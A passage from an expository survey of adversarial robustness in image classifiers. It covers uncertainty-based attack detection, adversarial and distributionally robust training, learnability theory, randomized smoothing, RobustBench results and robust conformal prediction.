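| CIFAR-10, variational, functions | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

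On digits, uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones almost perfectly when there is no attack. An attack makes most of the detectors discard nearly all the familiar images and keep the unfamiliar ones.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored above chance at detecting attacked digits, so Feng and colleagues go too far when they write that all the methods fail to detect attacked images. On clothing it scored 41.3%, which is below chance but well ahead of the other methods. More accurate inference may therefore represent some of the missing uncertainty, as Gal and Smith predicted, but the network's accuracy in labelling attacked digits was still under 1%.

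The attacker doesn't always have to target the uncertainty. Attacks that used repeated gradient steps only to change the label left most of the networks more certain about the attacked images than about clean ones. Single-step attacks did not, and detection scores against them stayed between 62% and 89%. This may explain some of the early optimism, because one of the first positive studies, by Rawat and colleagues in 2017, used only single-step attacks.

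A 2022 theoretical result by Tramèr, which Feng and colleagues cite, gives a reason to doubt any claim of near-perfect detection. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects every misclassified image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean one. If an attacker moves a clean image by up to $\varepsilon/2$, one could label the result by searching within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for any image that the detector accepts and using the network's label for that image. The search must succeed because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct. The search may take far too long to be practical, but a good detector would still imply that a robust classifier exists, so claims about detection deserve the same scrutiny as claims about robust classification.

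### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attack on uncertainty estimates can harm the people who rely on them even if every predicted label stays the same. Suppose a system classifies 100 cases and sends any prediction with confidence below 0.8 to a person for review. It is right in 90 cases, with confidence 0.95, and wrong in 10, with confidence 0.6. The person reviews the 10 mistakes, and the system accepts only correct predictions. If an attacker swaps the two confidence levels without changing any label, accuracy is still 90%, but the person reviews the 90 correct predictions and the system accepts all 10 mistakes.

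In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv introduced an attack of this kind that lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of incorrect ones. It does not change the predicted labels, so a user who watches only the labels would notice nothing. Feng and colleagues note that Galil and El-Yaniv applied it to Monte Carlo dropout as well as to ordinary networks. The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, which may be difficult outside an experiment.

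Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe a simpler threat from their own earlier work. The attacker raises or lowers the model's uncertainty on every input and needs no labels. Raising it could overwhelm a hospital with requests for unnecessary tests, while lowering it could let doubtful cases pass unchecked. They also summarise a study by Obadinma and colleagues, who attack calibration instead. One variant of that attack assigns each input a random target confidence. It does less damage but is harder to notice because the resulting confidence values have a more natural spread.

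Ledda and colleagues describe these attacks with one quantity, the *uncertainty span*. For a given image and a maximum size of change, it is the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can produce. An attacker trying to overload the system needs the upper end, one trying to hide mistakes needs the lower end, and Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker needs both. A narrow span therefore protects against all three.

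### Steadier estimates from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is designed to protect the predicted label, but Ledda and colleagues report that it also protects uncertainty estimates. Their evidence is a theoretical analysis and tests of published robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that these models have a narrower uncertainty span than ordinary networks and need no separate defence. Obadinma and colleagues had proposed two such defences, one of which trains the network on attacks against its calibration.

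Part of the effect arises because training that limits how far an attacker can move the scores also limits how far the attacker can move the uncertainty. Suppose the log-odds of the predicted label are 2, which is a confidence of 0.88. If an attacker can move the log-odds by only 0.5 in either direction, the entropy stays between 0.27 and 0.48 nats. If the attacker can move them by 5, the entropy can fall to 0.007 or rise to its maximum of 0.69.

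Ledda and colleagues' explanation is that an adversarially trained network is less confident than the true probabilities justify. If so, its uncertainty estimates are steadier but less well calibrated on ordinary images. A narrow span alone does not make an uncertainty estimate useful, because a network that gave every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero.

The finding also concerns the entropy of single networks, which cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues know of no study except their own earlier one that attacked epistemic uncertainty in work on adversarial robustness. They attribute the gap to adversarial training researchers' lack of interest in Bayesian models, which makes it hard to find robust networks with a principled measure of epistemic uncertainty.

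## Training for worst-case loss instead of average loss

Adversarial training made the uncertainty estimates more stable in Ledda and colleagues' tests, but its purpose is to keep the predicted label correct under attack. It trains the network to minimise worst-case loss instead of average loss. In Frei and colleagues' clustered data, a robust network and a fragile one both classify nearly all ordinary inputs correctly, so their ordinary risk differs little, and gradient training produces the fragile one. Their robust risk, which measures worst-case loss, differs greatly.

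### The min–max objective

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. Adversarial training aims at

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big],$$

with the average over the training sample in place of the expectation. The attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing the weights, and the learner chooses weights that do well against that choice.

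For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the score $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which was 0.96 in the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01. If $\mu_i$ is the average of $y\,x_i$, a positive weight on coordinate $i$ adds $w_i\mu_i$ to the average score, and the attack subtracts $w_i\varepsilon$. If the noise in the coordinates is independent, minimizing the worst-case loss means ignoring every coordinate whose signal $\mu_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, even if many such coordinates together would be useful without an attack.

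A deep network needs an approximation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$:

1. Add a random change within the ball to each image in a batch.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of projected gradient descent, moving every pixel value by $2/255$ at each step.
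3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

If step 2 found the exact maximum, step 3 would follow the gradient of the worst-case loss. Ten search steps usually come close to that maximum, but they make each update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also use a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss to $\beta$ times the largest divergence between the network's predictions on an image and on its altered versions. A larger $\beta$ gives robustness more weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

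### Learnability under attack

A low worst-case loss on the training sample does not guarantee a low robust risk. For ordinary risk, whether a low training loss guarantees a low risk depends mainly on the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the hypothesis class. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning two labels to them, it contains a predictor that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and empirical risk minimisation is then enough to learn it.

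Empirical risk minimisation is a *proper* learning rule, meaning it always returns a member of the hypothesis class. An *improper* rule may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that with an adversary, some classes can be learned by an improper rule but not by any proper one.

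Montasser and colleagues start their counterexample with points far enough apart that the balls around them do not overlap. Every predictor in the class outputs $+$ nearly everywhere and $-$ at a few hidden points inside some of the balls. No two predictors share a hidden point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The predictors differ in which balls they get wrong, and a training example shows only which of them are robust in its own ball. For any proper rule and any sample size, they construct such a class and a distribution for which some member has zero robust risk, but the rule returns a predictor with robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Joining the classes for all sample sizes gives a single class that no proper rule can robustly learn.

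A majority vote of any three predictors solves the problem. Since no two predictors share a hidden point, the vote answers $+$ throughout these balls, even if each predictor is fragile on its own.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper rule succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. The rule takes small subsets of the training sample and, for each one, finds a predictor that correctly classifies every permitted change to the subset's examples. It then selects predictors for a vote by boosting, a method that concentrates on the cases earlier predictors got wrong. At least five-ninths of the votes are correct for every permitted change to every training example. Because a small number of examples determines the vote, it also performs well on new data. The required sample size is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension. The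 two dimensions are of the same order for linear classifiers, but for some classes the dual is exponentially larger.

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose the class contains every possible predictor and the attacker may replace any input with any other. Then only the two constant predictors can have a robust risk below 1, and if one of them is always right, a single example is enough to identify it.

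Adversarial training approximates a proper rule, so its poor results on test images do not show that the task is unlearnable with the same data and the same class of networks. It is unclear how much this matters for photographs, because the counterexample depends on carefully placed hidden points. The improper rule searches through subsets of the sample, and the theorem does not limit how much computation this takes. For networks, the distinction between proper and improper rules is partly a matter of definition, since a vote of several networks is itself a larger network.

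### A budget for the whole distribution

Robust risk limits how far the attacker may move each input. *Distributionally robust optimisation* limits how far the attacker may move the distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le b}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

Here $W_c(Q,P)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ when moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, with labels held fixed. The budget $b$ limits only the average cost, so the attacker can make larger changes to the inputs where they do the most damage. Suppose fooling a classifier on any image takes a change of length 1, and the cost is the length of the change. An attacker who can move each image by at most 0.5 causes no errors, while one with an average budget of 0.5 can move half the images by 1 and cause errors on all of those.

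A duality theorem turns the supremum into a problem about single inputs:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma b+\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker faces a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of cost instead of a fixed limit. In the example, the best $\gamma$ is 1, and the formula gives the correct worst-case error of 0.5.

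Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) built a training method on this formula in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. If the loss is smooth and the penalty for moving a data point is a large enough multiple of the squared distance moved, the inner problem has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. The learner can then compute an upper bound on the loss under every nearby distribution, up to sampling error. But the large penalty limits this guarantee to modest changes in the distribution, and networks with the common activation $\max\{0,z\}$ do not satisfy the smoothness condition.

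Other versions of the method let the attacker change only how often existing inputs occur. These versions can protect groups that are rare in the training data, but not against an altered image that has zero probability under $P$.

### Errors on a small fraction of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the worst case differently. They draw the change $\delta$ at random from the ball and tolerate errors on a fraction $\rho$ of the draws. Under the 0–1 loss the objective is

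$$\min_h\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_\delta\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho\Big].$$

For other losses, they replace the maximum over the ball with the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. That number is hard to optimise, so their algorithm minimises an upper bound, the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations:

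$$\min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[\max\{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\alpha,\,0\}\big]\Big\}.$$

If 95% of perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and the other 5% give a loss of 2, the average loss is 0.195. With $\rho=0.05$, the conditional value at risk is 2.

Robey and colleagues proved that this relaxation lowers accuracy very little in high dimensions. For two Gaussian classes and changes of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$, the best linear classifier behaves as if an attacker could shift the class means towards each other by only $v_\rho$. This is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to a cap that holds a fraction $\rho$ of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions and with $\rho=0.01$, $v_\rho$ is about $0.042\,\varepsilon$, so protecting against 99% of the changes lowers accuracy about as much as protecting against every change of length up to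 $\varepsilon/24$. They also construct learning problems in which the relaxed goal needs a fixed number of examples, while the number needed for full robustness grows without limit as the tolerated fraction $\rho$ shrinks.

The calculation also shows that the relaxed goal is weak. It excludes rare directions, and an attacker looks for those directions. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $8/255$. The last column is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

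| Training | No attack | Repeated gradient attack | Right on 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, repeated gradient steps | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE, the best adversarial variant tested | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method keeps nearly all the ordinary accuracy and has the highest score in the last column. Its lead there is 5.65 points, not the "more than six" that Robey and colleagues claim. Under attack, it does as badly as ordinary training. Lowering $\rho$ improves its accuracy under attack but reduces its accuracy without one. However, the algorithm estimates the tail from random samples, which almost never come close to the worst change, as in the earlier linear example. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a sensible goal for a system that faces random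 noise, but a poor substitute for robust risk when an attacker chooses the noise.

### A guarantee from random noise

Random noise can still yield a guarantee against an attacker if the classifier uses it to vote. *Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives class A to a fraction $p_A>\frac12$ of all possible noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote remains A for every input within Euclidean distance

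$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the centre of the noise by $\delta$. Among all classifiers with the same $p_A$, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of votes for A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which exceeds one half when $\|\delta\| < R$.

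With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.326\approx0.58$. After a change of length 0.5, at least 63% of the votes are still for A. In practice, one estimates $p_A$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95.

The guarantee holds for any base classifier and any attack within the radius, but the radius is small compared with the changes allowed in the usual tests. On CIFAR-10, these tests let each pixel value change by up to $8/255$, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A radius of 0.58 covers changes to all pixel values at once only if each is at most about $2.7/255$. To reach 1.74 with $p_A=0.99$, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and few small photographs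 remain recognisable under that much noise.

### Benchmark scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a common attack, AutoAttack, which the paper *RobustBench* describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, take too long to design for every entry, so the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it accepts. It also includes results from adaptive attacks run by others, and reports the lowest known accuracy for each model.

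The table shows entries for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to $8/255$, as the leaderboard stood in April 2026.

| Year | Training | No attack | Lowest known under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | Adversarial, with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
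| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues' own attacks had left 46% accuracy, so their claim held up well, but the claims for several other defences did not. One defence that relied on an unusual activation function scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger combination of attacks. Four of the published methods listed score below 2%. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for defences near the top of the list. A network built on differential equations scored 71.28%, but attacks transferred from a related model reduced this to 64.20%.

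One entry classifies 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Its measured accuracy under attack is 32.64%, and a proof shows that its worst-case accuracy is at least 32.24%. Its true worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it is less than half the leader's.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading network on RobustBench scores 75.22% without an attack and 42.66% with one. Most studies of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, use a smaller radius, so their scores are not comparable with these. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, observe that researchers had studied adversarial training thoroughly on small datasets but had hardly explored it with ImageNet and newer architectures. A major reason is the amount of computation it requires. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, says adversarial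 training is hard to scale up because it has to run an attack on every batch.

### How far scale can go

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came with more data and larger networks. To find out how far this could continue, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

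where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images, and the other letters are constants. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The term $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data.

The formula was useful at the scales they could test. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its computing budget, and a network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one point. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching their estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. That is about a hundred million times the computation in all their experiments together, so the exact limit deserves little confidence, but the conclusion that scaling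 alone gives slow progress is much better supported.

To test whether people could do better, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people also correctly classified every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

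GPT-4 served as a fourth labeller. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original class, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues classed the other 727 images as invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one altered image of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

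The attack was designed to fool the network, not the people, so 90.46% is an optimistic estimate of human robustness. There were also few labellers, all of them involved in the research. The figure's closeness to the predicted limit of 90% may be a coincidence. But the invalid images are important because they contradict the assumption that a change of $8/255$ never affects the correct label. Attacks on fragile networks rarely reveal this, since a much less meaningful change is enough to fool those networks.

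### Overfitting and the cost in accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are far more accurate under attack on their training images than on new ones, as Schmidt and colleagues had found. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that after a certain point, usually soon after the first reduction in step size, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Prolonged ordinary training of deep networks seldom does comparable harm. Stopping adversarial training at the right moment achieved most of the gains reported for more elaborate methods, which is why the simple early-stopped network in the table does so well. Very large synthetic datasets address the cause of this overfitting, because the network need not see the same image many times.

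Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which it is. One strong feature equals the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, with probability 0.95. Each of many weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With 3,072 weak features and $\eta=0.054$, their average alone predicts 99.9% of labels correctly. But an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta\approx0.11$ can give the weak features exactly the distribution of the opposite class.

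Some inputs have a positive strong feature but weak features that point to the negative class. In ordinary data, these are mostly negative examples with a misleading strong feature, so an accurate classifier must label them negative. Under attack, they are mostly positive examples. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, regardless of how much data or computation is used to train it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both measures.

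Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs are different. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Balls of radius $8/255\approx0.03$ around two such images therefore do not overlap, so some classifier correctly labels every point in every ball. They concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth enough or generalise badly. Robey and colleagues cite this paper among the evidence that robustness reduces accuracy, which is correct for existing methods but omits the paper's main claim.

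Benchmark results partly support Yang and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble that combines an ordinary network with a robust one reaches 83.08% accuracy without an attack and 41.80% with one. Compared with the benchmark's leader, it gains almost eight points of ordinary accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the benchmark's ordinary one. But this comparison understates the gap, because the robust network is larger and uses hundreds of millions of extra images, and the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100% accurate.

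The separation of the training images ensures that the benchmark's labels do not contradict one another, so a perfect score is mathematically possible. But if some of the balls contain images that people would label differently, a network could get that score only by giving those images labels that people would consider wrong.

### Changes of another shape

Training against one kind of change may not protect against another. Suppose one linear classifier has 3,072 weights of 0.01 and another has a single nonzero weight of 30.72. Changes of up to $8/255$ per input value, an $\ell_\infty$ limit, can move either score by at most 0.96. Changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5 can move the first score by only 0.28, but can move the second by 15.4 by altering a single input value. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ changes cannot distinguish these classifiers because those changes can move both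 scores by the same amount.

The same happens in deep networks. Schott, Rauber and colleagues found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, then the most successful defence, was highly vulnerable to changes measured by Euclidean length or by the number of altered pixels. Training can cover several kinds of change at once, but the learner still has to know in advance which kinds to expect. A leaderboard score therefore measures robustness to only one set of changes.

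### Whether a fixed radius is the right target

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using the same radius everywhere. Their simplest example has two pairs of points in the plane, each with one negative and one positive point. The left pair is 0.2 apart and the right pair is 1.1 apart. No classifier can be robustly right on the left pair at a radius much above 0.1. At that radius, a horizontal boundary just above the right-hand negative point is as good as one midway between the two right-hand points. A radius large enough to favor the midway boundary would be too large for the left pair.

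They measure this conflict with the *margin rate* $\Phi_P(r)$, the probability that an input lies within distance $r$ of the boundary of the best ordinary classifier. If $\Phi_P(r)\le\epsilon$, the classifier with the lowest robust risk at radius $r$ has an ordinary risk within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. At a slightly larger radius, its ordinary risk can be far from the optimum. Suppose all the data consist of equally common pairs like the one on the left. Once the balls overlap, no classifier can be robustly right on both members of a pair. Giving both the same label then minimizes robust risk, but it is wrong on half the data. A classifier that is always right on ordinary inputs has a robust risk of 1.

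Chowdhury and Urner's alternative is an *adaptive* loss. It counts an error if the classifier mislabels $x$, or if its prediction changes anywhere in the largest ball around $x$ on which the best ordinary classifier's prediction is constant. Under this definition the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one, so the trade-off disappears. Because the best ordinary classifier is unknown, they estimate the radius for each training point as a constant $c$ times its distance to the nearest point with a different label. With $c=\frac12$, the radii in the example are 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and balls with different labels never overlap.

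One can train on random points from these balls. Chowdhury and Urner studied this for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. They proved that if the labels contain no noise, the rule's ordinary error still goes to zero as the sample grows. The theorem does not show that the rule becomes more robust, and the sample size it requires grows exponentially with the dimension. Robey and colleagues' results show that random points are also unlikely to include the changes an attacker would choose.

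Distance to the nearest differently labelled image is a poor guide to the safe radius for photographs. Measured by the largest change in any pixel value, the separation that Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 would give every training image a radius of at least $27/255$ with $c=\frac12$, but Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers misread some images after changes of only $8/255$. A few thousand images per class are too few, in so many dimensions, to show where one class ends and another begins. The adaptive radius drops the assumption that all images tolerate the same change, but it needs a better measure of when the correct label changes. Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images so that benchmarks can discard them. This would improve the scoring of test images but would not give the learner a radius for training.

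## Classifiers that abstain, answer with a set, or model the inputs

Adversarial training makes a network give one label for every image, including images so altered that Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers no longer recognised the original class. A classifier that could abstain or name several possible labels would handle such images better. Any claim for such a method has to include its refusal rate or the size of its sets, because a classifier can avoid all errors by refusing every input or always listing every label.

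### Refusing to answer after seeing the test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) puts no norm bound on the attacker's changes. The learner trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. An attacker who knows $h$, the training data and the true labelling rule $f$ may then replace any of $n$ ordinary test inputs with anything. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides which of them to answer. The rule $f$ is the same in training and testing and belongs to a known class of VC dimension $d$.

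The learner must be able to abstain because the training data may contain no information about the inputs an attacker chooses. It must also see the test inputs together before classifying any of them. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one input that the learner misclassifies can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, but a dense cluster of test inputs with no training examples nearby is suspicious.

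Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses this idea:

1. Train $h$ to fit the training labels.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule $f$ fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the search stops, $f$ and $h$ can therefore differ on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs that remain. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution, so it seldom rejects those either. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on the original, unaltered ones are both at most

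$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

For $d=10$, this is about 17% with 10,000 training examples and as many test inputs, and 2% with a million of each. Ordinary learning has a much smaller error, of order $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ in this setting. The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below 3.5%.

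The search takes at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, or about 50 for $\epsilon=2\%$. Each round fits one classifier to an artificial dataset. This dataset contains $n+1$ copies of every training example with $h$'s label and one copy of every remaining test input with the opposite of $h$'s label. The proof assumes that the fitted classifier makes the fewest possible errors on this dataset, which training a deep network does not guarantee.

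The flexibility of deep networks is a more serious obstacle. If a network can fit any labelling of its $n$ training images, its class has $d\ge n$ and the bound exceeds 1. Rejectron would also fail in practice, refusing almost everything, because some network would agree with $h$ on every training image and disagree with it on nearly all new ones. Version space learning leaves almost every new input unsettled for the same reason.

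Even for simple classes, the limit on refusals covers only inputs that nobody has altered. If an attacker alters 40% of the test inputs, the learner may refuse all of those as well as a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of the originals. In the usual robustness tests, the attacker alters every image, so the learner may refuse them all. The method limits wrong answers but does not recover the right ones, and an attacker can still make the classifier useless.

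Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight handwritten letters. Half of the test set was ordinary, and for the other half they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 grey levels. A second classifier learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the system refused to classify anything that looked like a test input. This kept errors low while refusing few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse without seeing the test inputs, refused 24.04% and had an error rate of 76.78%, which must refer to the altered letters alone because it made almost no mistakes on ordinary ones.

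The attack exploited the first classifier's mistakes without trying to fool the second, so it was not adaptive. Its thousands of near-identical copies are also easy to spot. The theorem holds against any attacker, but only for the full algorithm.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which sets aside some labelled examples for calibration. It gives each of these examples a score that is high when the classifier is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

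Suppose there are 19 calibration images and the target is 90%. The threshold is the score at position $\lceil 20\times0.9\rceil=18$ when the 19 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the correct label's score on the new image is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. It is among the lowest 18 with probability $18/20$, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces larger sets.

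The 90% is an average over inputs, so the guarantee would still hold if the sets contained the correct label for all of the easy 80% of images but only half of the hard 20%. The guarantee also gives no information about which label in a set is correct.

An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the test image after calibration. The table shows an image of a cat for which the classifier gives "dog" the highest probability. The attack changes the probabilities by at most 0.08.

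| Image | Dog | Cat | Fox | Deer | Labels with at least 0.15 | Labels with at least 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | dog, cat | dog, cat, fox |
| Attacked | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | dog | dog, cat, fox |

The original set contains the correct label, but the attack removes it and leaves a set that looks more certain. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) found that an attack with a very small radius on CIFAR-10 reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal sets (the share that contain the correct label) almost to zero.

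### Restoring coverage with larger sets

If one can prove that no permitted change moves a label's probability by more than 0.08, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.07 restores the guarantee, as the last column of the table shows. Any label in the original image's ordinary set is then also in the robust set of every altered version, so the robust sets contain the correct label under attack at least as often as the ordinary sets do without one.

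The less stable the classifier is, the larger the sets must be. If a permitted change to the input can move probabilities by 0.15 or more, the threshold falls to zero and every set contains every label. In an ordinary deep network, such changes can move probabilities by much more than that. Conformal prediction accounts for this instability by enlarging the sets, without making the network more robust.

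Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) introduced the first method of this kind in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. They averaged the scores over many noisy copies of the input, as in randomised smoothing, so that a small change to the input could move the average only slightly. Their method did not account for the error from estimating this average with a finite number of copies. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) showed that correcting for this error made the sets include every label. They then made the sets smaller by changing the score and the training.

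Zargarbashi and Bojchevski count the noisy copies on which a label's score passes a threshold. Suppose calibration requires a label to pass on 60% of copies, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A change of Euclidean length 0.25 can lower that share to no less than

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.6)-\tfrac{0.25}{0.5}\Big)\approx0.40 ,$$

so the robust set accepts any label that passes on 40% of copies. For a change of length 0.5, the requirement falls to 23%, which admits more labels. On CIFAR-10 about 150 copies per image were enough for small sets, while the sets of the best earlier method grew considerably with fewer than 2,000.

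Massena and colleagues avoid noisy copies by using a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits how far each score can move. The results on ImageNet, for 90% coverage and changes of Euclidean length up to 0.02, show how expensive robust sets can be:

| Method | Average set size | Coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (CAS), ordinary network | 1,000 labels | 100% | 7.920 s |
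| Lipschitz network | 111 labels | 97.4% | 0.012 s |

The smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels every time. The Lipschitz network reduced this to 111, which is still too many for most uses. The attack was also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.02 spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph moves each value by about a hundredth of one of the 255 steps in an image file. The two methods used different networks, so part of the difference in set size comes from training a more stable network, not from the conformal method.

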